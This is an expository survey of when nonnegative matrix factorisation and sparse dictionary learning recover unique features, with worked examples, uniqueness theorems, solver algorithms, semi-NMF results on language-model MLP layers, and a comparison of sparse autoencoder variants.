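$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = I\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}I$$

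Both products are exact NMFs with two atoms. With the identity on the left, the atoms are the coordinate axes and each activation mixes the two. With the identity on the right, the atoms are the activations themselves and each code has a single 1. Reordering and rescaling the atoms cannot turn one factorisation into the other.

There are infinitely many more. Scaling all vectors so that their entries sum to 1 puts the activations one-third and two-thirds of the way along the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Any pair of atoms that encloses them on that segment gives an exact factorisation. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) explains that a two-atom factorisation of a rank-2 matrix is unique only if the data reach both ends of the segment, which forces the atoms to lie there.

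### Nested features

Gillis and Rajkó also give a necessary condition for any number of atoms. In a unique NMF, no atom can be active only where some other atom is active. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two atoms and $z_1$ and $z_2$ their rows of coefficients, and suppose that $d_2$ is active only where $d_1$ is. Then for any number $c$,

$$d_1 z_1 + d_2 z_2 = d_1(z_1 - c z_2) + (d_2 + c\,d_1) z_2$$

If $c$ is positive and small enough, the new coefficients and the new atom are nonnegative, so the right-hand side is another exact NMF.

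Language model features plausibly come in hierarchies, which can make the factorisation non-unique. If $d_1$ stands for "dog" and $d_2$ for "poodle", then $d_2$ and $d_2 + c\,d_1$ fit the activations equally well for small positive $c$. This holds whatever the signs of the atoms, so it applies to semi-NMF as well. Sparsity doesn't remove the ambiguity, because replacing $d_2$ with $d_2 + c\,d_1$ never increases the number of active atoms. With nonnegative codes, more data narrow the range of possible $c$ only if they include activations in which "dog" is weak compared with "poodle".

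The ambiguity does not affect the "dog" direction or the "poodle" coefficients, which are the same on both sides of the equation. Gillis and Rajkó prove conditions under which a single atom is unique even though the whole factorisation is not, so one could claim that part of a dictionary is unique.

A quick test is to compare the supports of every pair of atoms. If one support contains another, an exact factorisation is not unique on those data. A rare atom may fail this test by chance, because the sample contains no activations in which it appears without the other atom. Passing the test proves uniqueness only when there are two atoms and both factors pass.

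### Separability

An NMF is *separable* if each atom appears alone in at least one activation. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews several fields, including remote sensing. There the atoms are the spectra of materials on the ground, and separability means that each material has at least one pixel showing only that material.

Under separability, the atoms are already in the data, up to scale, so an algorithm only has to find them. If the entries of each code sum to 1, every activation is a weighted average of the atoms, so the atoms are the corners of the data cloud. Trying every choice of $r$ activations out of $N$ would take about $N^r$ steps, but Arora and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find the atoms in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and in $r$. One approach solves a system of linear inequalities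 to test whether each activation is a weighted average of the others, and keeps the activations that are not.

The *successive projection algorithm*, which Fu and colleagues also describe, is faster when the atoms are linearly independent:

1. Pick the longest activation. A weighted average of atoms cannot be longer than the longest atom, so this activation is an atom.
2. Remove from every activation its component along that atom.
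3. Repeat until there are $r$ atoms.

The method tolerates some noise, but an early mistake affects every later choice.

Separable codes alone do not make an NMF unique among all NMFs. In the 2-by-2 example, the factorisation with the identity on the right has separable codes, but the other factorisation is also exact. Uniqueness also requires a condition on the atoms. When the codes are separable, one sufficient condition is that each atom has a dimension in which it alone is nonzero.

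If the corners the algorithm finds do not reproduce the data exactly, then no exact separable factorisation of that size exists, although noise alone can produce this result. Separability also looks implausible for language models, because it requires each feature to appear alone in some activation. An activation in the middle of a text probably carries information about the current token, its position and its context, so activations containing only one feature would be unusual.

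Superposition makes the problem worse. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues stored five features as a pentagon of directions around the origin. Nonnegative combinations of those directions fill the whole plane, so the cone they form has no edges to find. The usual rescaling that makes codes sum to 1 also fails when atoms can have negative entries.

### Sufficiently scattered codes

A weaker condition allows every activation to be a mixture. Suppose there are three atoms and scale the codes to sum to 1, so that each code is a point in a triangle whose corners represent the pure atoms. Separability requires a code at every corner. The *sufficiently scattered condition* (SSC) requires only that the polygon spanned by the codes contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, and that the polygon's boundary touch the circle only on the triangle's sides. For $r$ atoms the circle becomes a sphere,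 and the containment part of the condition is

$$\Big\{x : \sum_i x_i \ge \sqrt{r-1}\,\lVert x\rVert\Big\} \subseteq \{Zy : y \ge 0\}$$

For example, suppose the data contain every pair of the three atoms mixed in proportions $a$ and $1-a$, in both orders. The six resulting codes, such as $(a, 1-a, 0)$, form a hexagon with two corners on each side of the triangle. A short calculation shows that the hexagon satisfies the SSC exactly when the larger share $a$ is more than two-thirds. With $a = 0.7$, the codes are scattered enough even though no atom appears alone.

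If both factors of an exact NMF satisfy the SSC, the NMF is unique. This requires zeros in the atoms as well as in the codes, a condition that many applications cannot meet. An alternative is to choose, among all exact factorisations with nonnegative codes, the one whose atoms enclose the smallest volume. This means minimising $\det(D^\top D)$ while holding the sum of each atom's coefficients over the data set fixed. Fu and colleagues report a theorem that if the true codes satisfy the SSC and the true atoms are linearly independent, the minimum-volume factorisation is the true one. The atoms may have entries of either sign, so the theorem covers semi-NMF with no more atoms than dimensions.

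Deciding whether codes satisfy the SSC is NP-hard in general, but *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) shows that it is feasible at moderate size. Their method first runs a fast test that every scattered matrix must pass. For each atom, it checks whether a code with equal weight on all the other atoms is a nonnegative combination of the codes in the data. The SSC also requires every atom to be inactive in at least $r-1$ of the activations. A commercial solver then maximises $\lVert x \rVert$ subject to $\sum_i x_i = 1$ and $Z^\top x \ge 0$. The SSC holds if the maximum is 1 and only the unit vectors reach it. For up to ten atoms and ten times as many codes, the check took 6.3 seconds or less on average. Gillis and Luce put the practical limit at a few dozen atoms and a few thousand codes.

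The theorems apply to any exact factorisation that meets their conditions, including one that an algorithm has just found. So if the computed codes satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) and the computed atoms are linearly independent, the pair is the unique minimum-volume factorisation, however it was found. If the codes fail the SSC, the factorisation may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

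This certificate requires linearly independent atoms, so it cannot apply to the overcomplete dictionaries used on language models. Trained dictionaries also leave a residual, so even if their atoms were independent, the certificate would describe the reconstructions $DZ$ rather than the activations $X$. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) addresses noisy data but does not remove the restriction on the number of atoms.

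### Sparse codes without a sign constraint

Classical sparse dictionary learning drops the nonnegativity constraint and instead assumes that each activation uses at most $k$ atoms. Early uniqueness theorems required an enormous amount of data. One by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) assumes that every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent and that there are about $k+1$ activations for every possible set of $k$ active atoms. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, that is about $10^{98}$ activations.

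Cohen and Gillis (2019), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, proved that when the atoms are linearly independent, far fewer activations are enough to guarantee a unique factorisation than earlier results required. For example, suppose there are three atoms and each activation uses at most two of them. After rescaling, the atoms are the corners of a triangle in the plane, and every activation lies on a line through one of its sides. The atoms are the points where these three lines cross, so finding the lines recovers the atoms.

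Suppose four activations lie on one line. Any other dictionary must also cover them with three lines, so at least two of the four share one of its lines. Two points determine a line, so that line must be the original one. Three activations per line do not always guarantee a unique dictionary. Cohen and Gillis draw nine points that fit two different triangles, which refutes an earlier uniqueness theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki.

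For $r$ atoms, the lines become $r$ hyperplanes, each spanned by all the atoms but one. The dictionary is unique if every hyperplane contains at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{r(r-2)}{r-k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

activations, of which any $r-1$ are linearly independent. For a square dictionary with 512 atoms and 40 active, this comes to 554 activations per hyperplane, and each activation counts towards at least 472 hyperplanes.

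The theorem makes no assumption about probabilities, so features can be correlated as long as the data include enough activations in which each occurs without the other. Nested features, such as "dog" and "poodle", violate its condition. Every activation without "dog" also lacks "poodle", so the activations on the "dog"-free hyperplane all lie in a smaller subspace and cannot determine the hyperplane, however many there are. The condition is also hard to check at this size, because someone would have to rule out dependence in every set of 511 activations from the same hyperplane. Cohen and Gillis's proof yields an algorithm that searches through combinations of data points, but they call it impractical.

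Fast algorithms with guarantees come from assuming random codes. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied square, invertible dictionaries. Every row of $Z$ is then a combination of the rows of $X$, and if the codes are random and sparse enough, the rows of $Z$ are the sparsest such combinations. Their algorithm looks for those combinations by minimising absolute values. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) treated overcomplete dictionaries that are *incoherent*, meaning that no two atoms of unit length have an inner product larger than a small multiple of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Cohen and Gillis summarise what both results require:

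| | Spielman, Wang and Wright | Arora, Ge and Moitra | Cohen and Gillis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Square, invertible | Overcomplete, incoherent | Linearly independent atoms |
| Active atoms per activation | Order $\sqrt{r}$ | Order $d^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ | Any $k < r$ |
| Codes | Random | Random | Spread over every hyperplane |
| Activations, up to constants | $r \log r$ | $(r^2/k^2 + rk^2)\log r$, plus a term for accuracy | $r^3/(r-k)^2$ |
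| Fast algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |

With 4,096 atoms and 20 active, the bound for overcomplete dictionaries is about 14 million activations, ignoring constants, which is easy to collect from a language model. The sparsity limit is harder to meet, because in 512 dimensions $\sqrt{d}$ is about 23, so 40 active atoms would already be doubtful. Incoherence is easy to measure for a trained dictionary by taking the inner product of every pair of atoms. But the theorem concerns the true dictionary, and two nearly parallel trained atoms might only mean that training had split one true atom in two.

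### Volume-based recovery

Hu and Huang (2023) extend volume minimisation to sparse codes whose coefficients can be positive or negative. For square dictionaries, they minimise $|\det D|$ while requiring the absolute coefficients of each atom to sum to at most 1 over the data set. The minimum is the true dictionary if a geometric condition like the SSC holds, with a ball inside a cube instead of a circle inside a triangle. Sun and Huang (2024), in *Improved Identifiability and Sample Complexity Analysis of Complete Dictionary Learning*, show that about $r \log r$ activations suffice with high probability if each coefficient is independently zero or drawn from a distribution whose tails fall off at least exponentially. Unlike Cohen and Gillis's theorem, this result allows an occasional dense code. Checking the geometric condition exactly is also NP-hard.

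With nested features, the wrong dictionary scores better than the true one under this criterion. Assume nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1 for each atom, and replace "poodle" with "poodle plus $c$ times dog" as before. The "dog" coefficients now sum to $1-c$. Scaling them back up to sum to 1 multiplies the "dog" atom, and therefore the volume, by $1-c$, which improves the score. This agrees with Dorrell's result that no atom of an optimal dictionary is active only when another is.

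Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, the case that matters under superposition. They add a weighted sum of absolute coefficients to the logarithm of the volume and prove that the best solution is the true dictionary if the codes satisfy a stronger scattering condition. The codes are also unique if, given the true dictionary, minimising the sum of absolute coefficients recovers every sufficiently sparse code. This requirement is close to the restricted isometry property and similarly hard to verify.

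Their headline sample size is of order $(r^2/d)\log(r^2/d)$, or roughly 340,000 activations for 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. That figure assumes that the number of active atoms grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The underlying bound on the probability of failure is

$$4\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\log\frac{r^2}{d} - \frac{N k^2 d}{r^3}\right)$$

With 40 active atoms, it falls below 1 only after about 1.8 billion activations. That is still attainable, though the bound may be loose.

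No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution. Sun and Huang alternate between updating the dictionary and updating the codes. In a test with 20 atoms in ten dimensions and 200 samples, each with five active atoms, the total squared error in the recovered atoms was about $10^{-8}$. The test was tiny, and its data came from the model that the theorem assumes.

### Whether activations meet the assumptions

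The random models behind these sample sizes do not describe language well. In the overcomplete theorem, every set of $k$ atoms is equally likely to be active, and the coefficients come from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. In language, features for French text and French articles would not occur independently. If two features appear together 999 times in 1,000, only one activation in 1,000 helps to separate them. Such correlation invalidates the probabilistic guarantees, but the factorisation can still be unique unless the features are strictly nested.

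Researchers can test for independence only on the codes they have computed. If all the assumptions held and the algorithm found the optimum, those codes would match the network's own and look independent. If the codes are strongly dependent, an assumption is false or the algorithm did not find the optimum. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the dictionary could still be correct.

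Passing such tests does not show that the assumptions hold either. A recovery theorem guarantees that the method returns the model's dictionary if the activations come from a particular kind of sparse model. But the method returns some dictionary for any input and forces the codes to be sparse, so a sparse result does not show that the activations came from such a model. An *exact* sparse fit would be strong evidence of sparse structure if there were far more data than free parameters in the dictionary, because arbitrary data seldom allow such a fit, but dictionaries trained on language models do not fit exactly.

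A factorisation can fit the data exactly and pass every check but still have the wrong atoms. Suppose a network's true features are the two coordinates in the opening example, but the data contain only $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and mixtures of the two. The successive projection algorithm would return $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ as atoms. Each appears alone in some activation, the computed codes satisfy the SSC, and the factorisation is the unique one of minimum volume. The network's own codes satisfy neither separability nor the SSC, but this cannot be detected from the matrix. A new activation such as $(5,1)$ would reveal the mistake, because its only code in the computed dictionary is $(3,-1)$, which has a negative entry.

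## Nonnegative factorisation applied to activations

Since no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the best NMF, practical solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step. Most alternate between improving the codes $Z$ with the dictionary $D$ fixed and improving $D$ with $Z$ fixed. Each of these steps is easy because squared error is convex (bowl-shaped) in either factor alone, although it is not convex in both together.

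### Multiplicative updates and alternating least squares

The best-known solver comes from Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, whose 1999 paper launched research on NMF. It multiplies every entry of each factor by a ratio:

$$Z \leftarrow Z \circ \frac{D^\top X}{D^\top D Z}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \circ \frac{X Z^\top}{D Z Z^\top}$$

Here $\circ$ and the fraction bars work entry by entry. Nothing can turn negative, because every ingredient is nonnegative.

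Take the activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ again, and start with the atoms $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ and all coefficients equal to 1:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad D = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Z = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad DZ = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared error is 2. The update for the codes gives

$$D^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad D^\top D Z = \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Z \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

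and the error falls to 1.25. Updating $D$ in the same way brings it down to about 0.65.

Lee and Seung proved that neither update can raise the error. For one activation with code $z$, the error is a quadratic function of the code, with curvature determined by $A = D^\top D$. They replace $A$ with a diagonal matrix whose entries are $(Az)_a / z_a$. The new quadratic equals the true error at the current code and, because $A$ has no negative entries, is never below it elsewhere. The update moves the code to the minimum of the new quadratic, where the true error cannot be higher than before.

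Multiplicative updates can reduce the error and still converge to a poor solution, because an entry that starts at zero stays at zero. The zero in $D$ is harmless here, but suppose the first atom's coefficient for the second activation had also started at zero. The top right entry of $DZ$ would then stay at 0, while the data have a 1 there, so the error could never fall below 1. Raising that coefficient slightly would reduce the error, but the algorithm cannot do it. This is why, as Gillis notes, multiplicative updates do not always reach even a stationary point. They also converge slowly.

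*Alternating nonnegative least squares* solves each half of the problem exactly. With $D$ fixed, it finds the nonnegative code with the smallest error for each activation. From the same start, it gives the codes $(1.5, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, with an error of 0.5, and solving for $D$ then lowers the error to about 0.08. Without the sign constraint, the first code would be $(2,-1)$. The constraint stops the second coefficient at zero, and NMF tends to produce sparse factors in this way without a sparsity term. Each step takes more computation than a multiplicative update, and Gillis recommends a compromise that uses a simple formula to update one atom, or one atom's coefficients, at a time.

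These methods usually converge to a stationary point, which need not be the best factorisation. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Lu, Monsoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that sometimes does better. It starts from the truncated SVD, the best factorisation when signs are free. Rotating both factors together leaves their product unchanged, so the solver looks for a rotation that removes all negative entries. If it finds one, as it did on a dense synthetic benchmark and several audio matrices, the result is certainly a best NMF. Otherwise, it raises the remaining negative entries to zero and descends to an ordinary local minimum. The solver reached up to 30% lower error than competing solvers in equal time.

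Lu and colleagues also compared the factors that different solvers found in more than 400 experiments, and report distinct local minima in only four. But they count rotated factors as equivalent, and a rotation generally changes every atom. Their result therefore does not show that different solvers find the same atoms, which matters to anyone who wants to read the atoms as features.

### Chess and vision networks

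Plain NMF suits activations taken after a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each atom is then a pattern of neurons that fire together, and atoms can only add to one another.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) to a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. Most of their study used linear classifiers to look for known chess concepts, such as a passed pawn. NMF doesn't require a list of concepts, so they also used it to factorise the activations at each layer, and identified some atoms related to move selection. They called this part preliminary and a proof of concept.

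Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built a fuller method for image classifiers:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut them into crops, run the crops through the network, and average each crop's activations over image positions.
3. Factorise the resulting matrix with far fewer atoms than neurons or crops.
4. For a new image, keep the dictionary fixed and find the code by nonnegative least squares.

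For the class "chain saw" in ResNet50V2, a standard image network, the atoms seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Fel and colleagues estimated each atom's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each input. The method significantly improved people's ability to predict a network's outputs in two of the three scenarios tested.

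Such a dictionary describes one class at one layer, so it cannot support a claim about everything the layer represents. Late layers may also merge concepts that earlier layers keep separate. To split an unclear atom, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorise their activations at an earlier layer.

### Semi-NMF for signed activations

A product of nonnegative factors has no negative entries, so its squared error is at least the sum of the squares of the data's negative entries, however many atoms it has. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing to remove the negative entries may distort the structure of the activation space. Coordinates in the residual stream are arbitrary, so it is also unclear why an atom there should have nonnegative coordinates.

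Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010, drops the sign constraint on the atoms. With the codes fixed, the best dictionary is then an ordinary least-squares solution. The codes still need a multiplicative rule, but $D^\top X$ and $D^\top D$ may now contain negative entries, which would break the Lee and Seung update. Ding and colleagues separate the positive part of each matrix, $[\cdot]_+$, from the size of its negative part, $[\cdot]_-$:

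$$D \leftarrow XZ^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}, \qquad Z \leftarrow Z \circ \sqrt{\frac{[D^\top X]_+ + [D^\top D]_- Z}{[D^\top X]_- + [D^\top D]_+ Z}}$$

Everything under the root is nonnegative, so the codes stay nonnegative too.

The price is uniqueness. For any two atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ with coefficient rows $z_1$ and $z_2$, and any positive number $c$,

$$d_1 z_1 + d_2 z_2 = d_1(z_1 + c z_2) + (d_2 - c\,d_1) z_2$$

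The new coefficients are nonnegative for any $c$. Plain NMF also requires the new atom to be nonnegative, which is impossible for any $c$ if $d_2$ has a zero where $d_1$ does not. Semi-NMF has no such restriction, so it is never unique by itself when two or more atoms are in use. For example, if nonnegative activations fill the whole quarter-plane, a two-atom NMF must use the coordinate axes, but a semi-NMF could also use $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Choosing between the alternatives requires another criterion, such as minimum volume or sparse codes.

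### Semi-NMF on language models

Yun and colleagues applied a similar factorisation to the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, in 2021. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) is the most direct test on newer models. It factorises the activations of *MLP* layers, the blocks of a transformer in which each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. An atom is then a weighted group of neurons, and the direction it adds to the residual stream is the weighted sum of those neurons' vectors.

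Shafran and colleagues made the atoms sparse rather than the codes. At every step, they kept the largest 1% of entries in each atom and set the rest to zero, which leaves about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This rules out many of the alternatives above, since $d_2 - c\,d_1$ usually involves too many neurons. It does not rule them out when the two atoms share most of their neurons.

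Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 atoms per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, using 200 sentences that a language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared these atoms with large public sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, and with small ones of 100 atoms that they trained on the same sentences.

In a test of detection, a language model described each atom from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the atom's average similarity to activations from the fitting sentences to its average similarity to activations from the neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the semi-NMF atoms scored above zero. Overall, they did about as well as the public autoencoders and better than the small autoencoders. In Llama, the average score was 2.99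 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to typical ratios of about 20 and 1.6.

The main causal test was *steering*, which means adding an atom's direction to the activations while the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave the model the opening "I think that" and steered with each atom and its negative at seven strengths, generating eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign. A language model rated each atom's 112 continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the atom's description, and the comparison used the best combination for each atom. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested. It often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

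The scores were still low in absolute terms. In Llama, the average score combining concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 at layer 23, so most atoms steered weakly. Neither comparison with autoencoders is quite even. The public autoencoders had learned from far more varied text and at a different point in the network. The small autoencoders matched semi-NMF in data and size, but Shafran and colleagues found them unstable to train on so little data, with many atoms that were either never active or active too often. The result shows that semi-NMF works better on a very small data set, but not how the two methods would compare at an autoencoder's usual scale.

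Neither test measures how much of an activation the atoms reconstruct, so a hundred atoms could all steer well and still miss most of what the layer represents.

In a further experiment, the atoms for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the model's scores (*logits*) for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. The separation was not perfect, since amplifying Saturday's own neurons also raised the logit for "Sunday" by 0.7.

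This resembles the "dog" and "poodle" problem. The layer could have one feature for "day of the week" and another for what distinguishes Monday, or a single Monday feature that includes both. Factorisation alone cannot determine which. The interventions show that both groups of neurons affect the output, which fits either description.

Shafran and colleagues also factorised the dictionary itself, using fewer atoms each time, so that specific atoms merged into broader ones. In Llama, 46% of the tokens promoted by specific atoms were also among those their broad atom promoted most, compared with 5% for random pairings. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. They take this as strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the network. However, the method itself produces some overlap, because factorising the dictionary approximates each specific atom as a nonnegative combination of the broad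 ones, and the comparison with random pairings does not control for this.

### Number of atoms, starting point and scale

Reconstruction error cannot be used to choose the number of atoms. An extra atom can always have zero coefficients, so the best achievable error never rises as the dictionary grows. Shafran and colleagues instead looked at detection scores, which generally improved between 100 and 400 atoms but got worse at layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because that layer had fewer meaningful concepts than atoms. The number of atoms at which scores peak would depend on the sentences as well as the layer, so it would not be a count of the network's features.

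The starting point had less effect on the scores. Random starts, starts from the SVD and starts from *k-means* (a clustering method) gave similar detection and steering results. They took about 3,300, 2,500 and 1,500 iterations respectively to converge on average, with wide variation between layers. The three starts could still have led to different atoms despite their similar average scores.

Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 atoms and left larger dictionaries to future work, saying that these would need more engineering. Barez and colleagues report that systematic large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders remain limited. Scaling is difficult partly because the standard algorithm stores a coefficient for each pair of atom and activation, and goes through all the data at each iteration. With 16,384 atoms and a billion activations, it would store about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$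 coefficients and revisit them thousands of times. Related factorisations have online methods that process the data in batches. Encoding a new activation still requires solving a least-squares problem, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes the code directly with a learned function.

Nonnegativity also constrains the codes less as the dictionary grows. With 100 atoms in 14,336 dimensions, most activations have no exact code, and the best approximate code is usually unique. An overcomplete dictionary would need a sparsity constraint on the codes as well, which sparse autoencoders have and semi-NMF lacks.

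## Sparse autoencoders as approximate sparse coding

When only a few atoms can be active, finding the code for an activation requires a search over which atoms to use. Classical sparse coding runs this search separately for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses one small network, trained to approximate the search's result for every activation.

### K-SVD and matching pursuit

Classical dictionary learning alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, as NMF solvers do. A standard pairing is *orthogonal matching pursuit* for the codes and *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) for the dictionary.

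Matching pursuit builds a code one atom at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, selects the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats. The orthogonal version also refits all the selected coefficients by least squares after each choice. Take three atoms that form a triangle around the origin:

$$d_1 = (0,\,1), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)$$

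The activation $(\sqrt3, 3)$ equals $4d_1 + 2d_2$, and no other nonnegative code with at most two active atoms reproduces it. The activation's inner products with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 3, 0 and −3. If coefficients must be nonnegative, plain and orthogonal matching pursuit both select $d_1$ first, with a coefficient of 3. This leaves the residual $(\sqrt3, 0)$, whose inner product with $d_2$ is 1.5, so both select $d_2$ next. After this second round, plain matching pursuit has the code $(3, 1.5, 0)$, and further rounds bring it closer to $(4, 2, 0)$. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits both coefficients in the second round and reaches $(4, 2, 0)$ immediately.

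K-SVD then updates the atoms one by one:

1. Collect the activations whose codes use the atom.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
3. Replace the atom and its coefficients with the best one-atom approximation of what remains, which the SVD provides.

This update cannot raise the squared error, but the pursuit step can, because a greedy search with the new dictionary may find a worse code than the old one. The alternation can therefore fail to reach even a local minimum.

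Researchers applied sparse coding to language representations long before SAEs became popular. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace this work back to word embeddings, vectors that represent single words. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues tested embeddings by asking people to pick out the word that did not belong in a group. Precision was 46% for groups based on SVD dimensions and 92% for those based on nonnegative sparse codes.

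These searches take a lot of computation at the scale of a language model. Finding a code with 50 active atoms takes 50 rounds, and each round compares the residual with every atom. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) identify this repeated search as the main bottleneck of classical dictionary learning in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

### One trained pass

An SAE computes the code with a single matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function:

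$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

The first equation is the *encoder*, with weights $W$ and biases $c$. The second is the *decoder*, whose weights are the dictionary. Gradient descent trains both on batches of activations, and the original form of the loss for one activation is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_a z_a$$

The second term is the *L1 penalty*, which favours sparse codes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser and the reconstruction worse. (The factor of 2 only simplifies later formulas.) The atoms must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. Some SAEs instead multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, and Dorrell shows that this has the same optima up to scaling.

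The encoder has the same form as the first step of a standard iterative solver. Starting from $z = 0$, one step down the gradient of the loss, with negative entries then set to zero, gives

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta D^\top (x-b) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

where $\eta$ depends on the step size. This is an encoder whose weight rows are scaled copies of the atoms. The solver would use later steps to correct for overlap between atoms. An SAE has no later steps, but it can learn weights that differ from the atoms.

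### How the variants enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. If an activation extends 5 units along an atom that is perpendicular to all the others, the loss for that atom's coefficient $z$ is $(5-z)^2 + 2\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 5 - \lambda$. Every active coefficient shrinks by $\lambda$, and any coefficient below $\lambda$ becomes zero. Statisticians have known about this effect, called *shrinkage*, since the 1990s. Several newer SAEs avoid it by choosing which coefficients to keep without penalising their size.

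The table shows the results of four methods on two activations, using a dictionary of four perpendicular atoms. The first row lists the *pre-activations*, the encoder's values before it sets any to zero.

| Method | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 5, 3, 2, 0.2 | 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 |
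| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

*TopK* keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty and sets the L0 directly, but it gives every activation the same number of active atoms. In the table, it therefore drops a coefficient of 2 from the first activation but keeps one of 0.3 in the second. Its atoms also depend heavily on the random starting point, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025).

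*BatchTopK* keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so complex activations can have more active atoms than simple ones. But this makes an activation's code depend on the rest of its batch, so users usually switch to a fixed threshold after training.

*JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each atom and leaves any value above it unchanged. It can penalise L0 directly instead of the sum of the coefficients. But L0 changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training has to use the gradient of a smoothed version, and the amount of smoothing is a hyperparameter. A related design, the gated SAE, separates selecting the active atoms from estimating their coefficients.

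*Matryoshka* SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, train nested dictionaries. The first $m_1$ atoms must reconstruct the activation without help, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\sum_i \lVert x - b - D_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} \rVert^2$$

The aim is to keep broad atoms in the dictionary when narrower ones could replace them. This sacrifices some accuracy because, when all atoms are used, the best dictionary for this sum can reconstruct at best as well as one optimised only for that case.

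Costa and colleagues built an autoencoder whose encoder runs a fixed number of rounds of matching pursuit with the current dictionary. The encoder has no weights of its own, which halves the number of parameters. They compared this autoencoder with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, it reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level they tried. With ten active atoms, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it selected for any one image overlapped less.

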